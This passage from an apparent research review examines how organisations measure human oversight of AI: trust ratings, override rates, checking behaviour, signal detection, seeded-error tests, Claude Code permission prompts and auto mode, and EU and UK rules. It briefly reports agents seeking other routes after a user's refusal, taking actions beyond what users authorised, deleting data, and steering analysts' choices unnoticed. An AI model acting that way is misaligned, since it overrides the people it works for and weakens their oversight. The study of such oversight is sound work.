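| Amount of use | Usage log | Estimated hours and requests |
| Trust | How much of a bonus people stake on the AI being right | Trust questionnaire |

If there is a single tendency, every measure should correlate about equally with every other after correction for random error. If there are two constructs, the stake and the trust questionnaire should form one correlated group, and the measures of revising, following and using should form another. If there are four, the two measures in each row should correlate more strongly with each other than with anything else in the table. The measures may instead group by method, with self-reports correlating with other self-reports and behavioural measures with other behavioural measures, whatever they are meant to capture. Much of the weak link between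 trust and reliance would then come from differences in how they are measured.

The adviser's task would suit such a study because a score with a cut-off gives both a weight of advice and a decision. In some cases, participants should choose whether to open the AI's score, so that the researchers can measure use. In others, the score should appear automatically, because otherwise the researchers would know the weight of advice only for people who wanted advice. The researchers should ask for a first answer in only a random selection of cases, because recording one may itself change behaviour. They should also calculate the weight of advice and the switch rate from different cases, so that the same lucky decision does not count in both.

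The study would have to be much longer than most experiments. If an agreement rate based on 15 cases has a reliability of 0.18 to 0.30, raising the reliability to 0.8 would take roughly 140 to 270 similar cases per person. Estimating a correlation of about 0.25 to within 0.10 would take about 340 people. This might be feasible in a workplace over several weeks, which would also give participants time to develop habits. The researchers could then give a random half of the participants feedback on the AI's accuracy and see which measures changed and in which direction.

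There may be no published study that has taken all four measures from the same people. Spillner and colleagues measured trust, agreement and switching in the same people, but collected no numerical estimates and did not let participants choose whether to use the AI. Himmelstein's studies covered stated preference, choice of advice and revision of forecasts, but were more about comparing sources than about reliance on any one of them. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, often together. Five used a trust-in-automation scale and four used ratings of perceived trust. The common measures they discuss do not include usage logs.

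## How far people check before accepting

None of the four measures records what people do between seeing an AI's output and accepting it. One programmer may test code from an AI assistant on an empty file and a very large one before accepting it, while another accepts it without reading it.

Checking means looking at evidence that could show the output is wrong. A doctor might check a recommended dose by looking up the patient's kidney results before accepting it. Rereading the recommendation is a check only if the mistake would be visible there, as a dose written in grams instead of milligrams might be.

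### When too little checking is complacency

Human factors researchers call insufficient checking complacency. To set a standard for how much checking is sufficient, Moray and Inagaki proposed around 2000 comparing people with an optimal observer, who checks exactly as often as the system's reliability and the harm a missed error would cause justify. By this standard, someone who checks less often is complacent, and someone who checks more often is too sceptical.

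In the simplest case, a check is worth making if:

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose a claims handler can check an AI's summary in five minutes, a check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error causes ten hours (600 minutes) of extra work later. If 1% of summaries are wrong, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 600 = 4.8 minutes on average, slightly less than the five minutes it takes, so a handler who never checks is not complacent. If 2% are wrong, a check saves 9.6 minutes, and never checking is complacent. The judgement also depends on whose time and losses are counted, because the handler spends the five minutes but the insurer or the customer may suffer from the error.

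A person who misses an error is not necessarily complacent, since even an optimal observer misses some. If the best strategy is to look at a gauge every ten seconds, and a fault shows for only three seconds, the observer will miss it 70% of the time. People can also look at the right moment and fail to understand what they see. A person with a clean record was not necessarily vigilant, because the system may have made no errors.

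Comparing people's monitoring with that of an optimal observer can change whether it is judged complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people should have divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Participants monitored the automation less efficiently when its reliability was constant and high, but their monitoring improved over time, which is inconsistent with complacency according to the paper. The best strategy in this simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, so researchers cannot assume that a more reliable system always justifies checking it less often.

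Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A reviewer who checks carefully in a test with little other work may therefore check much less on a busy day.

### Opened sources

The most direct record of checking is a log of whether people opened the evidence, such as the original file or the web pages that a chatbot cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a small study of nine chatbots in which the researchers asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers but didn't mention the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them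 only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

These low rates don't show how many answers went unchecked. Some students may have already known why leaves change colour in autumn, which was one of the questions. Some references also show a preview when the cursor passes over them, so students could check these without clicking. Even when a student did click a reference, that is poor evidence that they read it.

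Click rates depend heavily on how easy the evidence is to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, two documents were one click away on the same page. Only three people never opened either document, and 64% opened both for every claim. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. The 208 participants were also explicitly asked to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, which may have made them more careful.

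Sources can influence people who never open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that links may reduce over-reliance if people follow them, but increase it if people take their presence as a sign of credibility. According to *Show me the evidence*, participants in that study relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, but they opened any of them only 22% to 28% of the time, so a click log would have missed much of the effect.

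### Time, tests and people's own accounts

Time per case is easier to record than checking but harder to interpret. A reviewer may take a long time because they were answering email, or finish quickly because they are an expert who knew where to look. Better tools can also shorten a review. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that highlights the facts an AI takes from a question and where it uses them in its answer. The 63 users spent about 47 seconds verifying a highlighted answer, nearly 25% less than without highlights. They also became better at recognising correct answers, but the paper likens its results to findings that misleading citations cause people to trust wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) accordingly measures accuracy as well as time when it compares explanations, selected passages and full source texts as aids to checking.

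For generated code, a company can record whether the programmer ran tests. Tests can catch errors, but only in the situations they cover. If the assistant wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. Agents can also run tests unprompted, so a log of passed tests may not show that a person checked anything.

Surveys give much higher figures for checking than click logs do. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time but not always. Only 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Someone who checks one answer in fifty belongs to the 94.7%, so the survey does not contradict the logs. People report less checking when the questions are more specific. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a survey about an assistant for human resources questions,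 52% said they never or rarely clicked the sources. The paper warns against treating this figure as a direct measure of trust.

People also mean different things by checking. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) looked for reputable sources that agreed with the AI, while another read the output and investigated only "if something seems off". Others checked grammar and tone. One student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) found problems by running code. Another treated agreement between different AI responses as a check, which would work only if the AI systems made different mistakes.

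### Eye movements and trust

Eye tracking records where people look without interrupting them, so it suits pilots and drivers, who often check by glancing at an instrument. In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments on whether people who trust automation look at it less. They distinguished trust based on how well the automation performs, how it works and what its designers intended. People with more trust in the automation's performance looked at the automated task less often, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such relationship. Averaging all three into an overall trust score could therefore hide the link with attention.

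*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* also found a consistent relationship between stated trust and gaze, in a driving simulator where 35 people did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. The task makes gaze a more informative measure of trust, because each glance at the road takes time away from the task, whereas a driver with nothing else to do might watch the road out of boredom.

Neither result shows that trust makes people stop looking, because people who look less also see fewer failures, which may increase their trust. Looking less may be sensible if the automation performs well, so researchers need to estimate how much looking is optimal. People can also look at an instrument while thinking about something else, or look at it often just because it is in the middle of the panel.

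### Do people who check more catch more errors?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong. Participants could check the answers by questioning the chatbot, searching the web or using another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. 82 people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sites, and they did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

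Yet when the chatbot was wrong, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more likely to find the right answer. The result was the same when the researchers compared people who had visited any such websites with people who had visited none. Visits to other AI tools predicted higher accuracy overall, but mainly on questions where the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the relationship was too weak to detect. A second AI may therefore have helped people confirm correct answers more than spot wrong ones.

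The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict or mislead, and took the wrong options from common search results. For example, the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which is part of France, when asked which country has the most forest per person. A website that ranks territories alongside countries could seem to confirm this answer. The extension also recorded which tab was open, but not what the person read there. Because participants chose whether to check, those who did may have found the questions harder. The study shows that a count of visited pages can be a poor guide to who will catch an error, but it doesn't show that checking is useless.

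*Show me the evidence* compared randomly assigned groups. Among participants who saw no explanation of the AI's verdict, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. But the group without explanations did not reject detectably more of the AI's wrong verdicts. It used 36% of them, while the other groups used 32% and 39%. The explanations summarised the evidence, and some participants said they had spotted faulty logic by reading them, so people who opened fewer documents may have checked the verdicts by reading the explanations instead.

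Review time has a similar weakness. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant's advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one of those two, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their preference, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

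| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers with at least one source opened | 46% | 37% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the person named the error | 38% | 30% |

The differences in opening sources and naming the error could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. Trust ratings did not detectably differ, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the drop in review time.

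People who answered questions first reviewed faster and let more errors through. They also accepted more correct answers, so the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 percentage points). Less careful checking may not explain all of the time saved. The answers this group reviewed fitted their preferences better, and they asked for fewer changes of that kind. They had also already thought about two of the three topics, which may have made the answers quicker to read.

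Total review time also did not show which parts of an answer people had neglected. Among people who answered the assistant's questions, those shown an error in a part it had asked about identified the error 23% of the time, compared with 37% for errors elsewhere. Review time was about the same in both cases.

People could not have found these errors by opening a source, because every paragraph reported its sources accurately. They had to compare the answer with the list of requirements beside it, which required no click. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues also tried errors that contradicted a source. Only one person found such an error, while six found a broken requirement, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. A log of opened sources is a useful measure of checking only when the sources contain evidence of the error.

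### Noticing an error and accepting it anyway

People sometimes notice an error and still leave it uncorrected. At the end of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues told participants about each error and asked whether they had noticed it. Participants said they had noticed the specific problem in 162 faulty answers, but they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of those cases. When they had only suspected that something was wrong, they had left it unchanged 90% of the time.

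Hearing about an error may have led some of them to remember noticing it. Others may have considered it too minor to bother with, since the decisions were imaginary and asking for a change meant writing a request. At work, a reviewer might let a known error pass to avoid a delay or an argument with a supervisor. Eye tracking and source logs would show that the reviewer had checked. Asking for longer reviews would not help, because the reviewer had already found the error.

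## Which measures predict whether errors are caught

Noticing an error prevents harm only if the reviewer also acts on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. Serious harm may be too rare to be a useful measure, so an organisation that wants to test its overseers needs to measure outcomes closer to their daily work.

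The most obvious measure is the catch rate, the share of errors that the overseer catches. An overseer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the organisation also has to count the correct outputs that the overseer blocks, which psychologists call false alarms.

With an AI agent, the overseer also has to stop harmful actions in time. A programmer who discovers an hour later that an agent has deleted a database has found the error too late to prevent the harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to change what happens as well as knowledge of the situation. A single refusal may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request.

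Finally, someone has to notice when the whole system develops a fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer noticing that a model has become less accurate across many patients. A radiologist who corrects the same mistake 40 times without reporting it has a good catch rate, but the mistake will keep reaching colleagues who may miss it.

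### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can miss an error because it looks just like a correct output, or because the reviewer has doubts but not enough to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well a person tells errors from correct outputs, and response bias is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive.

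In the usual model, every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Errors look worse on average, but some sound outputs look worse than some errors. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, researchers can calculate both quantities from two rates:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

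response bias = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer rejects correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. A reviewer with a positive response bias tends to accept doubtful outputs, and one with a negative bias tends to reject them.

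The override rate combines both quantities with the system's error rate:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

The two reviewers who each overrode 12% of an AI's outputs differ greatly in sensitivity:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Response bias | 0.4 | 1.0 |
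| Override rate if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases | 12% | 12% |
| Override rate if the AI is wrong in 1% of cases | 5% | 11% |

The last row assumes that the reviewers' catch and false-alarm rates stay the same when the AI improves. Reviewer A would then override less than half as often as Reviewer B, and a manager might conclude that A had stopped paying attention, even though A would still catch four times as many errors as B.

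Urging Reviewer B to object more readily would not make B a good overseer. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, B would catch about 58% of errors but also block about 42% of correct outputs. B needs better evidence, more time or more knowledge of the subject.

These estimates are rough because each reviewer saw only ten errors. A's true catch rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%, and B's from 6% to 51%. The formula also gives an infinite sensitivity for a reviewer who caught all ten. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how people work with AI, describes a standard correction for this, which adds half a case to each count, and recommends estimating sensitivity across several tests.

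The paper also gives a formula for the best threshold. It is a ratio, namely how many times more likely the reviewer's impression has to be if the output is wrong than if it is correct:

best threshold = (share correct / share wrong) × (value of accepting a correct output + cost of blocking it) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing it)

Suppose the second fraction is 1/9, because missing an error matters nine times as much as a false alarm. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the best threshold is 9 × 1/9 = 1, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 who uses it catches 89% of errors and blocks 11% of correct outputs. If only 1% are wrong, the best threshold rises to 99 × 1/9 = 11, at which the same reviewer catches 61% of errors and blocks about 1% of correct outputs. The catch rate can therefore fall after a system improves, even if the reviewer is just as able and makes the best possible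 decisions.

People may do worse than this ideal. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking a more accurate system can cost more. It also gives a reason to count errors as well as measure their rate. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

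Response bias can also change without affecting accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not detectably differ between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, with a response bias 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone. Those who had the tools showed no detectable shift. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their response bias was no different.

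The lower threshold was for saying that a theme was present, so the experiment does not show whether recommendations make people slower to object to an AI. If the task had been matching suspects to evidence, a lower threshold would have meant more false accusations.

Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. A lending system's decision can be unfair by one standard and acceptable by another, so a reviewer's catch rate on the same decisions could depend on which standard is chosen.

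### Approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of these prompts.

Such a high rate suggests inattention, but it's compatible with any catch rate if dangerous commands are rare enough. If 1% of commands are dangerous, the 3% that users reject could include all of them or none. An approval rate proves that people miss errors only when errors are more common than rejections, because:

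highest possible catch rate = override rate / error rate

If 6% of commands were dangerous, users who rejected 3% could catch at most half. Anthropic believes most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), gave an approval rate of 93%. The rise since then could mean that users became less careful, or that the agent asked to do fewer things they objected to.

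To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it was harmless. Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Allowing only for chance variation, the true rate for such testers is probably between about 12% and 16%.

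Anthropic did not publish how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity from these figures. It would be about 0.8 if they rejected 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which ordinary users reject all prompts, and zero if they rejected 13.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. They may have read less carefully over time, or become more reluctant to interrupt the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. The catch rate may also have been lower because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

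Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands, so the low rejection rate for commands does not simply reflect a general reluctance to object. A plan may be easier to understand than a command, and users may expect to have a say in it. But users can reject a sound plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors either.

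The testers differed from ordinary users in ways that could have raised or lowered the catch rate. They were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they had less reason to read each prompt. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the commands were clearly dangerous. An ordinary user may face a subtler problem, such as a routine deletion in the wrong folder.

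Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. In the article, it announced that an automated reviewer called auto mode would replace permission prompts by default for most individual and team subscribers, and advertised that auto mode increased their output. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), but Anthropic designed the product and published the comparison, and the result depends on which commands the test used. In March, Anthropic had reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It said then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

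Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate in this test only from 89.0% to 89.6%, though a specialist with more time might find errors that a classifier misses.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures measure the outcome that matters most, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. A model also graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

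People can catch far more under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The reported figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven, compared with about 54% when a model reviewed the actions. Yan's participants had only 18 actions to review, more than a third of them out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones.

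A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-bounds actions that went ahead. An organisation that counted how many risky actions required human approval would have missed this failure.

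Approval prompts can also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, some of which must also be among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command can run a long script that the prompt doesn't show, so reading the prompt carefully would not reveal the danger.

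### Wrong scores in child protection

A technical fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see how professionals respond to faulty outputs in real work. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool that scored calls to its child-protection hotline from 1 to 20 for risk. Staff used the score, the call and the family's records to decide whether to investigate. The county later learned that the fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of the correct values, so staff had seen some wrong scores.

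In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and staff could override the label only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label but only 57% of those labelled wrongly, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher.

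Staff also compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of underscored cases led the agency to offer services, compared with 15% of the other investigations. This suggests that staff had good reasons to investigate. But outside the highest-risk cases, they did not clearly correct scores that were too high.

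De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff did not follow the tool blindly, which the data support. It's less clear that staff recognised the wrong scores as errors. Cases wrongly labelled mandatory were less risky, on the correct data, than the label implied, so staff who relied on the call and the records would have investigated fewer of them even without looking at the score. The result for the family is the same either way, but the difference matters for oversight of the tool, because staff can correct many individual decisions without anyone reporting that the tool is broken.

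The override rate did not reveal the fault either, because a manager who saw that staff overrode 34% of mandatory labels could not have known whether the labels were wrong or staff had other reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But they might also have trusted that summary and stopped consulting the original records. The staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so later recruits might not do as well.

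Grimon and Mills's later trial offers more evidence that professionals can improve on a risk score. Giving social workers access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and that requiring an investigation above some threshold would not have helped. The improvements were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. The comparison with the score alone rests on statistical estimates because, for legal and practical reasons, no group of families had decisions made by the algorithm alone. The trial measured harm directly, but it included no scores known to be faulty, so it does not provide a catch rate.

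### Seeded errors

Organisations rarely learn of a fault like Allegheny's in time to study it, but they can plant errors themselves. In a seeded-error test, an organisation places known errors among real cases and records what the reviewer does. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener flags it, and then notifies the screener that it was a test.

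The same method works for AI. A hospital could add wrong AI findings to a radiologist's queue, and an insurer could alter some of the summaries its claims handlers read. The organisation then compares the catch rate with the false-alarm rate on sound outputs, and makes sure that no seeded error affects a patient or customer. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was of this kind.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes similar tests, in which people oversee a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. It contrasts these tests with checklists, which might cover whether the overseer has had training or whether there is a stop button. A checklist is much cheaper, but an overseer could satisfy every item and still miss most errors.

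The hardest problem for a seeded test is that real errors are rare. To estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, an organisation needs about 60 errors per reviewer. If the AI makes ten errors in the 5,000 cases a reviewer handles, adding 60 makes errors about seven times as common. The reviewer may then become more alert or object more readily, and either change would make the test overstate the share of errors they catch in normal work.

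Spreading the errors across many people avoids this, but then the result applies only to the group. Anthropic's test used one dangerous command per person, so it cannot show whether everyone has a 13.6% chance of catching an error or 13.6% of people always catch it and the rest never do. An organisation choosing overseers would need to know which is true.

Invented errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, but 17% of the 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions. The two sets involved different kinds of behaviour, so realism may not explain the whole gap. Still, testing only on the invented attempts would have underestimated the miss rate on the real actions. Reusing the system's own past errors would make a test more realistic, as long as reviewers do not recognise them.

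Reviewers who expect a seeded error this week may check everything, which would make the result a poor guide to an ordinary week. A permanent programme that seeds errors at unpredictable times reduces this problem because the chance of a test becomes part of normal work. But reviewers who are used to tests may assume that a glaring real error is another test, and respond more slowly.

The test also has to define the right response. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts cancelling an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and says the reviewer should instead raise the matter with the person responsible for the decision. A test that offers only "accept" and "reject" would not credit a reviewer for this. Most seeded tests also use separate errors in single cases, so they don't show whether anyone would notice a system-wide fault. To test that, an organisation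 could set one input to zero across many practice cases and see whether reviewers report the pattern.

Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that these tests require people who can design and interpret experiments, that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after the system or the staff change. Organisations therefore have good reason to ask whether a measure they already collect could replace the tests.

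### What each measure can predict

None of the four measures can replace a test with known errors, but some of them provide useful partial evidence.

**Weight of advice** is probably the least useful measure in its usual form, an average over all estimates, because rejecting the few faulty ones hardly changes a reviewer's average. This is an inference from how the measure works, since the main judge-advisor experiments studied how people use advice and did not ask them to catch faults in it. Calculating the weight separately for sound and faulty advice would be more informative. A reviewer who can tell them apart might give sound estimates a weight of 0.9 and faulty ones 0.1, rather than 0.9 to both. But researchers would need to know which estimates are faulty, as they do in a seeded test.

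**Override rates** poorly predict whether errors are caught when errors are rare, because most overrides are then false alarms. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, catching every error instead of none raises the override rate by only one percentage point. Differences in false-alarm rates can easily hide that increase. The switch rate also combines responses to wrong and correct outputs.

An override rate is most useful together with an independent estimate of the system's error rate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer overrides 1%, at least four fifths of the errors go uncaught, even if every override is correct. This minimum follows from arithmetic alone. Direct evidence on how well override rates predict detection would require both figures for the same people, but Anthropic's approval rate comes from ordinary users and its catch rate from hired testers.

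There is some direct evidence that **usage logs** predict whether errors are caught, if the logs record recent workload. In Anthropic's test, the number of prompts a tester had already answered predicted the catch rate, which fell by about two thirds between early and late prompts. Total hours of use over a month might not predict the catch rate in the same way, because they could reflect either growing skill or growing carelessness.

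Logs can also show where nobody reviewed anything. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Without a prompt, users cannot reject a command at that point, but they may still intervene later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

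**Stated trust** has the most direct evidence, which suggests that trust is related more to response bias than to sensitivity. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their latest trust rating was high and rejected more correct ones when it was low. Signal detection theory would predict this if trust mainly moved the threshold for objecting. Lower trust would then raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, without helping doctors tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

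Trust ratings can also miss differences in how often people catch errors. Zheng and colleagues detected no difference in trust between two groups, although one accepted considerably more faulty answers. The aviator study related trust to the use of automation but did not test whether pilots caught the automation's errors.

Asking people how carefully they review an AI's work has limits too. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they checked all or most of the agent's code carefully, 61% often let at least one kind of action through with little scrutiny. A manager who asked only about code would have missed this. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others, so knowing about the danger is not a reliable sign of care. These findings are all self-reported, and the survey did not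 test whether anyone caught an error.

People may also be unaware of how much an AI has influenced them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent. Several decisions had two defensible answers, and for each one a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured. On decisions about how to do the analysis, the analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither answer was wrong, so the trial could not measure how often analysts catch errors. But a reviewer who doesn't know where an argument came from may have no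 reason to check it.

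## What regulators ask organisations to count

An organisation may have to convince a regulator that its human reviewers do more than repeat an AI's answer. Regulators in Europe and the UK have suggested ways to check this, including counting overrides, measuring response times and testing reviewers with planted errors.

### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The article does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, but having an employee simply click "approve" is not enough. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes European guidelines that require oversight to be more than "a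 token gesture".

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. According to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the court ruled that a decision counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated score, even if a person makes the final decision. An agreement rate cannot show how far decisions depend on a score, because a lender's staff might make most of the same decisions without it, as the judge in Dane County did. To measure that dependence, the lender would also have to withhold the score in some cases or record initial judgements before staff see it.

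A decision reviewed by an employee may still count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the review, according to *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, sent this document with a letter to the Dutch tax service. The tax service had more than 100 tools for selecting cases that needed extra attention, and reported human involvement for over three quarters of them. The authority told it to establish whether that involvement was meaningful.

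The UK has kept the distinction but changed its legal consequences. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its draft guidance on the rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. In a draft impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

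Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and can disregard, override or reverse that output. These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one of the act's annexes, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Article 14 sets no minimum override rate or catch rate, so organisations preparing for it have to choose their own measures.

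### Three lists of indicators

The most detailed list comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives error detection rate and override frequency as examples of performance indicators for oversight. It also suggests testing from time to time how people decide without the system.

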